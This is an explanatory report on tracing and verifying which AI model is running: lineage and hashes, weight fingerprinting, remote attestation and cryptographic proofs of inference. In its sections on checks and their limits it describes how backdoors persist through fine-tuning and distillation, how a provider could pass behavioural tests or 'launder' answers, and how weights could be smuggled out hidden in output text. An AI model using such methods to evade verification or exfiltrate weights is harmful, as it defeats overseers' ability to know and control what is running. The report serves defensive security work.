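To roll back to an earlier version, the company needs the old files and the prompt, template and tool definitions it tested with them. If version 3 arrived with a supplier database tool that returns dates in a new format, restoring only the version 2 weights creates a combination that nobody has tested. Rolling back also doesn't undo what the newer model did, so clerks still have to check the payments it prepared.

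Withdrawal marks a version as unfit for use. The company should keep the version's hash on record because logs and provenance statements refer to it. Investigators may also need a locked copy of the files. The rollback system has to check for withdrawals, or it could automatically restore the flawed version.

A list of forbidden hashes is easy to evade, even by accident. If someone corrects a spelling mistake in a withdrawn model's documentation, the manifest hash changes and the model no longer matches the list. Listing the hash of the weights file as well would catch this copy, but not one stored at lower precision. A list of approved hashes works better for deciding which models may start, because servers refuse everything else. The company has to follow the recorded lineage to find derived copies that are already running.

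### Four meanings of "same model"

People who call two models the same may mean that every byte of their files matches. They may mean that the weights are equal once loaded, although the file formats differ. They may also mean that the models share an ancestor, or that they behave alike. These meanings come apart in common cases:

| Change | Same bytes | Same weights in any format | Same descent | Same behaviour |
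|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model | No | No, since rounding changes the numbers | Yes | Often close, but needs testing |
| Merge of two models | No | No | Yes, from both | Unknown until tested |
| Added adapter | Only the base model's files | Only the base model's weights | Yes | Usually different, by design |
| Changed system prompt or template | Only the unchanged files | Yes | Yes | Can differ greatly |
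| Different hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly, with occasional different answers |

Storing weights at lower precision is called quantisation. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. These levels are usually chosen separately for each small group of weights. Quantisation shrinks the invoice model from 14 gigabytes to about 4. The original can't be recovered from the copy, because many different originals would round to the same copy.

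The size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its importance. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that compares samples of two models' weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones. A copy of Mistral-7B quantised (rounded) to 4 bits scored 0.998 against the original. The fine-tuned model Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b scored 0.9998 against its base model, Llama 2, and the tool misclassified it as a quantised copy. The comparison is rough because the two pairs have different base models, but fine-tuning apparently changed the weights less than quantisation did, even though quantisation is meant to preserve a model's behaviour.

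A merge combines the weights of several models, often by averaging each weight, as in 0.6*A* + 0.4*B*. Tests of *A* and *B* don't establish how the merged model behaves, and any problem that would justify withdrawing either one also casts doubt on the merged model.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model. In LoRA, a common method, the software adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the matrix's original 16.8 million. The base model's file stays the same, so a check of that file alone will pass no matter which adapter the server loads.

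A system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a benchmark for model identification with 149 model instances and 13 kinds of change. Five of the 13 leave the weights alone: three styles of prompt, sampling settings, and the addition of retrieved documents to the prompt. The company can therefore name each deployment by hashing the model's manifest together with the adapter, prompt, template, sampling settings and version of the inference software.

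Hardware affects outputs because computers round after each addition, and different processors add numbers in different orders. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice still gives 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer may diverge. A useful definition of "same behaviour" has to allow for these differences, for example by comparing decisions about invoices instead of exact wording.

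### Which changes need a new review

Whether two models count as the same version depends on what the earlier approval relied on. An engineer can verify a format conversion by loading both files and comparing every weight, and then only has to check the new files for code or altered templates. For new hardware, running a fixed set of invoices on both machines and comparing the outputs should be enough.

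A 4-bit copy of a model should go through all the behavioural tests again, including those for prompt injection, because the earlier results were for different weights. Simple rounding adds no training data, so the company doesn't have to investigate the data again, as it would for a fine-tuned model, a merge or an outside adapter. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which planted backdoors survived later fine-tuning, so further training is no evidence that a flaw in the parent model has gone.

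Prompt changes vary more in how much review they need. Automated tests are probably enough for a spelling correction, but a person should review any change to the rule about bank details. A full review of every edit would be safer, but a company that edits its prompt weekly would need 52 a year and would soon start skipping steps. Limits outside the model make a lighter review easier to justify, because the payment cap holds whichever version is running. Since the lighter review relies on those limits, a new tool or a higher cap should trigger a security review even if the model's hash stays the same.

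### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and linked each one to any parent its publisher had declared. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned models and the rest were quantised copies. Some families reached a depth of nearly 40 generations.

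Documentation gets thinner from one generation to the next. Of all models, 67% had a model card, the document that describes a model's use and limits. A child's card was about half as long as its parent's on average, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording indicates they were generated automatically. The licence changed in about 48,000 (15%) of 320,065 parent-child links. Many of these changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement, but its most frequent replacements were Apache 2.0 and MIT, which have no such condition.

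These trees contain only the relationships that publishers declared. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier count in which more than 60% of models on the site had no declared parent.

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tried to fill in missing metadata for 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers on each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file, which derivation tends to change in predictable ways. For example, quantised copies gain settings that describe the quantisation. The classifiers correctly predicted 97.7% of model types and 91.3% of task labels.

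The predicted labels raised the number of chains with a traceable method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788, so the method could not be traced in about three quarters of these chains before. The share of licence patterns with a conflict barely changed, from 34.8% to 36.8%. The predictions are useful for deciding what to investigate, but a predicted licence isn't permission from the copyright holder. The method also starts from declared parent models, so it can't detect a parent that a publisher conceals.

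### What publishers release and what users look for

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software. The two groups differed significantly on where 16 of 20 kinds of information belong. For example, 67.5% of publishers put training settings in the README file, while 42.0% of users look for them in a configuration file. Some of the disagreement may be about words. Most publishers put test results in the README and users most often expect them in the model card, but these are the same file on Hugging Face.

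Only 22% of publishers said they fully document more than 80% of their models, and lack of time was the most common reason for leaving documentation incomplete. About three in ten publishers and a similar share of users had traced a model's descent beyond its immediate parent. Most publishers relied on tags and model cards to verify a base model, while 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users audited the model or inspected its weights.

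In the survey, publishers most wanted standard names, compulsory version numbers that indicate the kind of change, and a visual family tree of models. Users also wanted standard names, but ranked a compulsory model card and disclosure of parent models higher. Hugging Face could meet several of these requests by requiring a parent field and filling in the hash automatically. The survey is weak evidence about publishers and users as a whole, because only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part.

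### Inferring descent from the weights

If a publisher conceals a model's parent, a hash can't reveal it, but many statistical patterns in the weights survive further training. Cisco, which makes networking equipment and security software, released the open-source Model Provenance Kit in April to look for such patterns. The documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* describes five signals:

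1. Embedding anchor similarity starts from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. The kit measures how similar selected embeddings are to each other, then checks whether the other model has the same pattern of similarities.
2. Embedding norm distribution compares how large the embeddings are, using a histogram for each model.
3. The norm layer fingerprint compares the weights of the small layers that rescale values between the larger ones. Fine-tuning changes these very little.
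4. The layer energy profile measures the overall size of the weights in each layer and compares the resulting curves from the first layer to the last.
5. Weight-value cosine compares corresponding layers directly, using a sample or summary of their weights.

The kit combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1 and leaves out any it can't compute. It excludes the tokenizer from the score because unrelated models often share one.

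Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of links the kit reported that were real) and 94.6% recall (the share of real links that the kit found), which means the kit missed three relationships and reported one false link. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to four, but this explains the missed relationships better than the false link. According to the documentation, Cisco set the weight of each signal using a 111-pair benchmark. If these are the same pairs, the kit will probably do somewhat worse on new models.

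The kit's verdict can also mislead when two models share a design. If their configurations match closely enough, the kit reports a "Confirmed Match" regardless of the weights. But Cisco's definition of provenance, the Model Provenance Constitution, does not count shared architecture as evidence that one model descends from another, since two teams can train the same design separately. A user should therefore check the weight-based score as well as the verdict.

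### Academic tests of the same idea

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models were trained independently. The order of a model's hidden units, the intermediate values inside a layer, is arbitrary, so reordering them consistently changes the files but not the answers. A fine-tuned copy normally keeps its parent's order, while a separately trained model would share it only by chance. The basic test makes *T* randomly reordered copies of one model, then compares the original and each copy with the other model. If the two models are independent, the probability that the original matches better than every copy is 1/(*T* + 1), or one in 1,000 for 999 copies.

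With faster versions of this test, Zhu and colleagues found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 design. One of the models had trained on 750 billion further tokens. Someone can hide a copy from these versions by reordering its hidden units after fine-tuning. A second test withstands reordering because it matches up the units before comparing them. Unlike the first, it doesn't give an exact probability, but it separated all the related pairs the researchers tried from the independent ones. It also works on part of a model, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to create Llama 3.2-3B.

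Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the matching step by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of the hidden units, *M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ. Reordering the units with a matrix *P* has no effect, because *W*ₒᵤₜ*P*ᵀ*PW*ᵢₙ = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ. They then split the product into two parts:

*M* = (tr(*M*)/*d*) *I* + *E*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries, *d* is the matrix's width and *I* is the identity matrix. Even unrelated models have a large component proportional to *I* after training, so only the remainder *E* is useful for tracing descent. The method separated related from unrelated models without error on two sets of small models. It also correctly classified ten public models, three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated. It only works on models with the same dimensions, and it doesn't show which of two related models is the parent.

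For quick checks on public models, modelDNA reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of downloading the 15 gigabytes of a typical 7-billion-weight model. Bin Adil and Aamir report no errors on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs of models. Even if those 107 pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%.

The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged, because the same proportions apply to their sampled weights. For the merged model Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the possible parents, and the estimate can be misleading if a true parent is missing from the list.

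All of these methods work poorly for distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). A student that starts from random weights inherits none of its teacher's weights. Cisco's definition still counts distillation as descent, while Zhu and colleagues and Thakur and Khoury class such a student as independent. Cisco's definition is more useful for security because specially built backdoors can pass from teacher to student, as work cited by Chang and colleagues shows.

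Behavioural comparison may reveal some of these connections. Chang and colleagues, who work for Cisco and the model-analysis company VAIL, compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen family using both companies' methods. NVIDIA built some Nemotron models from Qwen weights, and both methods placed these unusually close to Qwen. For Nemotron models with NVIDIA's own weights, Qwen made up 11.9% of the nearest neighbours by weights, almost exactly its share of that method's catalogue. By behaviour, Qwen made up 20.4% of the nearest neighbours but only 14.9% of the catalogue. One possible reason is that NVIDIA used Qwen models to generate training data, but the comparison isn't enough to confirm this.

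A similarity score alone doesn't prove copying. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that people argued over the number for days before seeing it beside the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Cisco's definition treats doubtful pairs as unrelated, which is sensible before accusing anyone of breaking a licence. A company searching for descendants of a poisoned model should treat doubtful pairs as related, since a missed backdoor does much more harm than an unnecessary review.

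### When the provider controls the version

If the invoice company rents a model through a provider's endpoint, it has no files to hash. Providers commonly offer a general name that moves to newer models and a dated name that is supposed to stay fixed. The dated name is better for pinning, but the company has to trust the provider to keep it fixed. Chang and colleagues note that changes to prompts, hosting and remote updates can alter a model's behaviour without changing its descent. The provider can also retire the old version, which makes rollback impossible.

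The company can log the version name in each response and run a fixed set of test invoices every day. If an unannounced change affects 1% of invoices, a random set of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it affects one invoice in 10,000, the chance is 2%, so the tests would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. The contract should therefore require notice of changes and a period when both versions are available.

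A provider's control over its models has also become a legal issue in the United States. On September 25, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That ruling didn't settle whether a provider's control is a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

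A company that runs pinned open weights on its own servers doesn't depend on a provider in this way, because Northfield can't change files the company has already downloaded. But Northfield also can't repair or withdraw those files, so the company has to find out about flaws and replace the model on its own.

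## Proving which model is running

The invoice company can verify a model file and still not know which model answers its requests, even on its own servers. An engineer may point the inference server at another folder after the check, or an intruder may change an answer on its way to the agent. The company knows even less when someone else runs the model. Suppose its servers are full at the end of the month and it hires a hosting provider to run the invoice model for a few days. It sends the provider signed files and gets back text, but nothing in the text shows that the provider used those files.

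A provider can save money by substituting something cheaper for what the customer requested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the options: a smaller model when demand is high, weights at lower precision, skipped layers, a shortened prompt, less reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar request. If the provider does this only occasionally, the customer can't tell from the text.

Substituting another model can also invalidate earlier tests. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that an auditor needs to know whether the running model is the one outsiders evaluated, because the results may not hold for a modified version. Sharif, in a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force, writes that no production system signs each output in a way that ties it to a particular model version.

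Customers can look for three kinds of evidence, and each requires trust in something different:

| Evidence | What it examines | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Whether the service's answers resemble those of a reference copy | The reference copy, and that the provider treats test requests like any others |
| Remote attestation | A hardware-signed report of the software on the machine | The chip maker, the chip's resistance to attack, and whoever sets the expected values |
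| Cryptographic proof | Whether an answer follows from a committed set of weights | The cryptography, the verifying program, and the source of the commitment |

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Asking a model for its name doesn't prove which model is running, because it may repeat a name from its system prompt. Auditors instead send chosen prompts and compare the answers with those of a known copy of the claimed model. The newsletter aneralabs calls the pattern of answers a behavioural fingerprint, and reports that such fingerprints identified substantial substitutions with high accuracy in controlled experiments. Model Equality Testing, a related technique, checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

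These comparisons have found large differences between real services. *DiFR* (2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving Kimi K2, an open-weight model, in which some reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference copy. The evaluation established that customers were getting a different service, but it couldn't identify the cause. It used coarse statistics about how the model called tools, so a fault in the software that formats tool calls could have lowered the score as much as a cheaper model would.

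Smaller or rarer changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the genuine model approves 90% of a set of difficult invoices and a cheaper one approves 80%. If the provider switches entirely to the cheaper model, the company needs about 70 test invoices for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the provider substitutes only one answer in ten, the approval rate falls to 89%, and the company needs about 5,700 test invoices for the same chance of noticing and the same false-alarm risk. A provider that recognises the test invoices can also evade the test by sending them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one.

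Faults can go unnoticed even when nobody is cheating. *DiFR* describes a bug in Anthropic's inference service that substantially degraded its performance and went undetected for weeks.

A provider that cooperates can supply better evidence than text. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, computes a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it produces while running. In its developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms, across several types of graphics processor (GPU). The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking it is much faster than generating the answer.

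However, the customer needs the weights and the full prompt to check a fingerprint. The invoice company has both because it supplied the model, but Song points out that a customer of a closed model has neither. Song describes "laundering", in which a provider writes the answer with a cheaper model and then runs the real one over the finished text. The activations would be genuine, so the checker also has to judge whether the real model would plausibly have chosen those tokens.

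### Measurement, signed report, freshness check and key release

Remote attestation provides evidence about the machine rather than the model's answers. It usually accompanies confidential computing, the use of hardware-protected environments like the one Atlas uses to train models. The evidence depends on a root of trust, a component that everyone relies on for a critical security function. C2PA gives the Trusted Platform Module (TPM) as a widely adopted example.

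In September, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets the builder of a model decide when and where others can decrypt the weights. Suppose Northfield Models licenses a closed model to the invoice company, which insists on running it on its own servers. The exchange in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* would work roughly like this:

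1. Northfield delivers the weights in encrypted form and signs the conditions that a machine must meet to receive the key.
2. The company starts its inference server in a protected environment, and the hardware computes a measurement, *m*, which is essentially a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The server asks a key broker for a challenge, *n*, a number the broker uses only once. It also creates a key pair for receiving secrets, with public key *pk*.
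4. The processor signs a report that ties the three together, *R* = Sign(*m*, *n*, *pk*). If Northfield's conditions require it, the GPU provides a signed report too.
5. The broker checks the signature, the certificates that link it to the chip maker, and whether anyone has revoked them. It also checks that the report contains the challenge it has just issued.
6. If the measurement meets Northfield's conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key with *pk*, so only that server can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

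The challenge ensures that the report is fresh. Without it, the company could save a report from an approved server, install different software and send the old report to the broker.

The same exchange can show a customer which model a provider is running if the measured program does two more things. It has to hash the weights when it loads them and include the hash in the report, because the measurement covers only the software. It also has to sign every answer with a private key that never leaves the protected environment. Without the signatures, the customer knows which model the machine had loaded, but not whether a particular answer came from that machine.

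Checking the report also requires knowing the correct measurement. A customer can compare the reported measurement with a published value, ideally one computed from source code that outsiders can rebuild. If the provider alone sets the expected value and does the comparison, the customer still has to take the provider's word.

### What the public tests leave out

All 91 cases in the public test suite for the Weight Custody Manifest pass. They test the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the model server in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Passing the suite therefore shows that the code follows the specification, but a company still has to test the machines it plans to use.

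OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU and AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. This is better evidence that the design can work, although it comes from the standard's developer.

Large companies already use attestation for AI. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Google described a service in November 2025 that gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation against "internal reference values". noze also reports that Google serves models on an attested platform that uses TPUs, its own AI chips, so Song's statement that attestation doesn't extend to TPUs is too broad. Google's check protects the service from a tampered machine, but because the reference values are internal, the check alone doesn't let a customer identify the model.

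### Protecting the weights from theft

A developer may care more about theft than substitution, because anyone who copies the weights has the model permanently. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research on using these tools to protect model weights and users' data. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, a thief who takes a disk or a backup from the invoice company gets only encrypted files. An administrator who copies the files to an unapproved machine can't get the key there.

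Northfield can also withdraw access later. This stops the broker from releasing the key again, but a server that already has the key in memory may keep using it until it restarts, so Northfield should make servers renew their access at short intervals.

Encryption can't stop the model's answers from leaving the system, because users need to read them. An attacker who controls the approved software could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary text. At one hidden bit per token, copying a 14-gigabyte model would take 112 billion tokens, so a cap on outgoing text would make this very slow. A competitor may not need the weights. Sharif cites an incident, reported in February 2026, in which three AI laboratories used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the capabilities of a leading model. A key broker would not have prevented this, because the accounts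 used the model through its normal interface.

### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Help Net Security notes that physical attacks on confidential computing chips have been documented, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved them. An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to extract secrets that no remote attacker could reach. The most damaging secret is the key that signs attestation reports, because an attacker who has it can produce a validly signed report that names any software. The broker can't tell whether the key is still inside the chip, so it can reject a stolen key only after someone has discovered the theft and revoked the certificate.

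The party under suspicion often owns the hardware. When the invoice company checks its hosting provider, the provider has the servers in its own building. When Northfield licenses its model to the invoice company, the invoice company has the servers. noze reports that the threat model for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation is therefore strong evidence against a remote intruder or a careless administrator, but weaker evidence against an owner with money and a reason to cheat. A large cloud company has a lot to lose from being caught, which is a non-technical reason to trust it.

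### How a cryptographic proof works

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the machine. The provider shows by mathematics that an answer follows from a particular set of weights, and the customer can check this without having the weights or repeating the computation:

1. Commitment. The provider computes a value from the weights and publishes it. The provider can't later find different weights that fit the value, and customers can't work out the weights from it.
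2. Proof. After answering a request, the provider has a record of every intermediate number in the computation. It commits to this record too, then shows that the numbers satisfy the equations that define the model.
3. Verification. The customer's program takes the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof, and accepts or rejects.

Checking can be much cheaper than computing because a random test exposes a wrong result. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. With 4,096 rows and columns each, the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers, *r*, and test whether

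*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

which takes about 50 million. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ for almost every choice of *r*. Systems for language models use more elaborate tests, in which the customer doesn't need *A* or *B*. They usually derive the random choices from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so that the provider can't prepare for them.

### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Its proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. Anthropic wants to guard against routing services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and attackers who tamper with the output. It also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on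 the pace of AI development.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with about 400 billion weights, of which roughly 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
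| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Cost compared with ordinary prompt processing | 72 times the GPU time across all runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is a big improvement since February, when *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the slowdown from zero-knowledge proofs in the thousands. Proving still takes too much computation for most everyday answers. FlashProve reached its speed by proving 24 requests together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes, which is much too slow for a conversation. That delay is acceptable for a payment that already has to wait for a clerk.

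The invoice company could check 1,000 proofs in about 15 minutes by running 24 checks at once, if its machine has enough memory. This works because one thread can check a proof nearly as fast as 24 can. Checking the proofs one after another, at 17 seconds each, would take almost five hours. The company would have to download about 19 gigabytes of proofs.

The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that their protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and hides the weights. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and someone still has to compare them by hand. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artefact,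 and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

### The proven model isn't quite the served model

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, and rounding makes their answers differ between processors. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that results also depend on the software and on how many requests the server handles together. This variation is a problem for proofs, which need a computation with exactly one correct result. FlashProve gets one by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

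Solberg reports that FlashProve's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A long answer is almost certain to contain such a difference. If each token differed independently with a probability of 6.8%, fewer than one in 1,000 answers of 100 tokens would match throughout. Consistent with this, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that serves the ordinary model would therefore fail an exact check of almost every full answer.

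By default, FlashProve checks one token per request, the one after the window of text. It can also check every token of a stored reply at about the same speed, using a looser rule that allows some departures from the model's first choice. But text that satisfies the looser rule may not have come from that model, so a customer has to look at the limits before relying on the result. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice of tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as valid.

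Two other November systems, Sable and FlashProve-Next, also address the mismatch. In Sable, the provider serves the integer version, so the proof and the service match exactly. FlashProve-Next keeps the normal floating-point service and checks randomly chosen parts of the computation, allowing for rounding.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in a full test | 400 billion weights | 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
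| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops | A random sample of the computation and tokens |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | By design, but the argument for the fastest version is unfinished |

Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens, which costs 6.4 cents. Its integer model loses some accuracy. For the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the integer version's top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. On the newer Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge test fell by up to 1.6 points. The invoice company would have to treat the integer version as a new version and test it again. About 19,000 Sable proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, but that doesn't matter when the host sends the proofs to the invoice company, because the company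 already has the weights.

FlashProve-Next has the opposite weakness. With its default thresholds, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song, an independent researcher, argues that realistic cheating would change more than this, since sending a request to a cheaper model changes nearly all of the computation. The thresholds can be lowered, but a proof at 10% takes about 6.6 times the resources of one at 50%. The system still needs tests on large models.

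### Checking a random sample of answers

The invoice company doesn't need a proof of every answer to catch a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose the provider substitutes a cheaper model for 10% of answers. The company checks 1% of answers at random, and a check always detects a substitution. The chance that any given answer is both substituted and checked is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the probability of catching at least one in *n* answers is

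1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Answers | Substituted, on average | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 99% |

At FlashProve's measured overhead, proving 1% of requests would take 0.7 to 0.95 times as much GPU time as processing all the prompts, which is a lot but no longer unreasonable.

The calculation holds only if the provider can't predict which answers the company will check. The company should choose which answers to check after it has received them, and the provider has to keep enough data to prove any of them. A missing proof has to count as a failure, or the provider could claim to have lost the records of every substituted answer.

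The check also has to accept honest answers. If the company checked one token in each of 50 answers from an honest provider running the ordinary 16-bit model, FlashProve's exact rule would reject three to five of them. The company would then have to decide how many rejections indicate cheating, which would make the test statistical again.

Spot checks deter a provider that wants to save money on many answers, but they do little against one that cheats rarely. If the provider substitutes one answer in 1,000, the company needs about 460,000 answers for a 99% chance of catching it. An attacker who wants a single fraudulent payment approved will probably avoid being checked. The company should therefore ask for a proof whenever the amount is large or the bank details are new, and use random checks for the rest.

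### What lies outside the proof

A proof can be valid even when the provider ran the wrong model. FlashProve identifies a model by its commitment, so a customer who gets the commitment from the provider it suspects learns only that the provider used the model it chose. The invoice company should compute the commitment itself or get it from Northfield. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, the provider can prove that the model produced the fraudulent approval as easily as it can for any other answer.

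In a blog post on verifiable inference, Kind separates the integrity of the model from the integrity of its input, settings and output. The input may differ from the text the customer sent, for example because the provider has added a system prompt that customers never see. A provider could use such a prompt to make the model favour a particular supplier. FlashProve-Next makes the provider commit to its hidden prompts, so it can't change them unnoticed, but customers still don't learn what the prompts say.

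The proof also does not cover the tools and software around the model. Song excludes the truth of results from outside tools, so an answer based on a false supplier record would still pass verification. Nor does the proof cover what happens after the model produces its text. If an attacker has altered the program that runs the invoice agent, the model can return the correct account number with a valid proof, and the program can still send a different one to the payment tool. The company therefore still needs the payment service's check against the supplier database.
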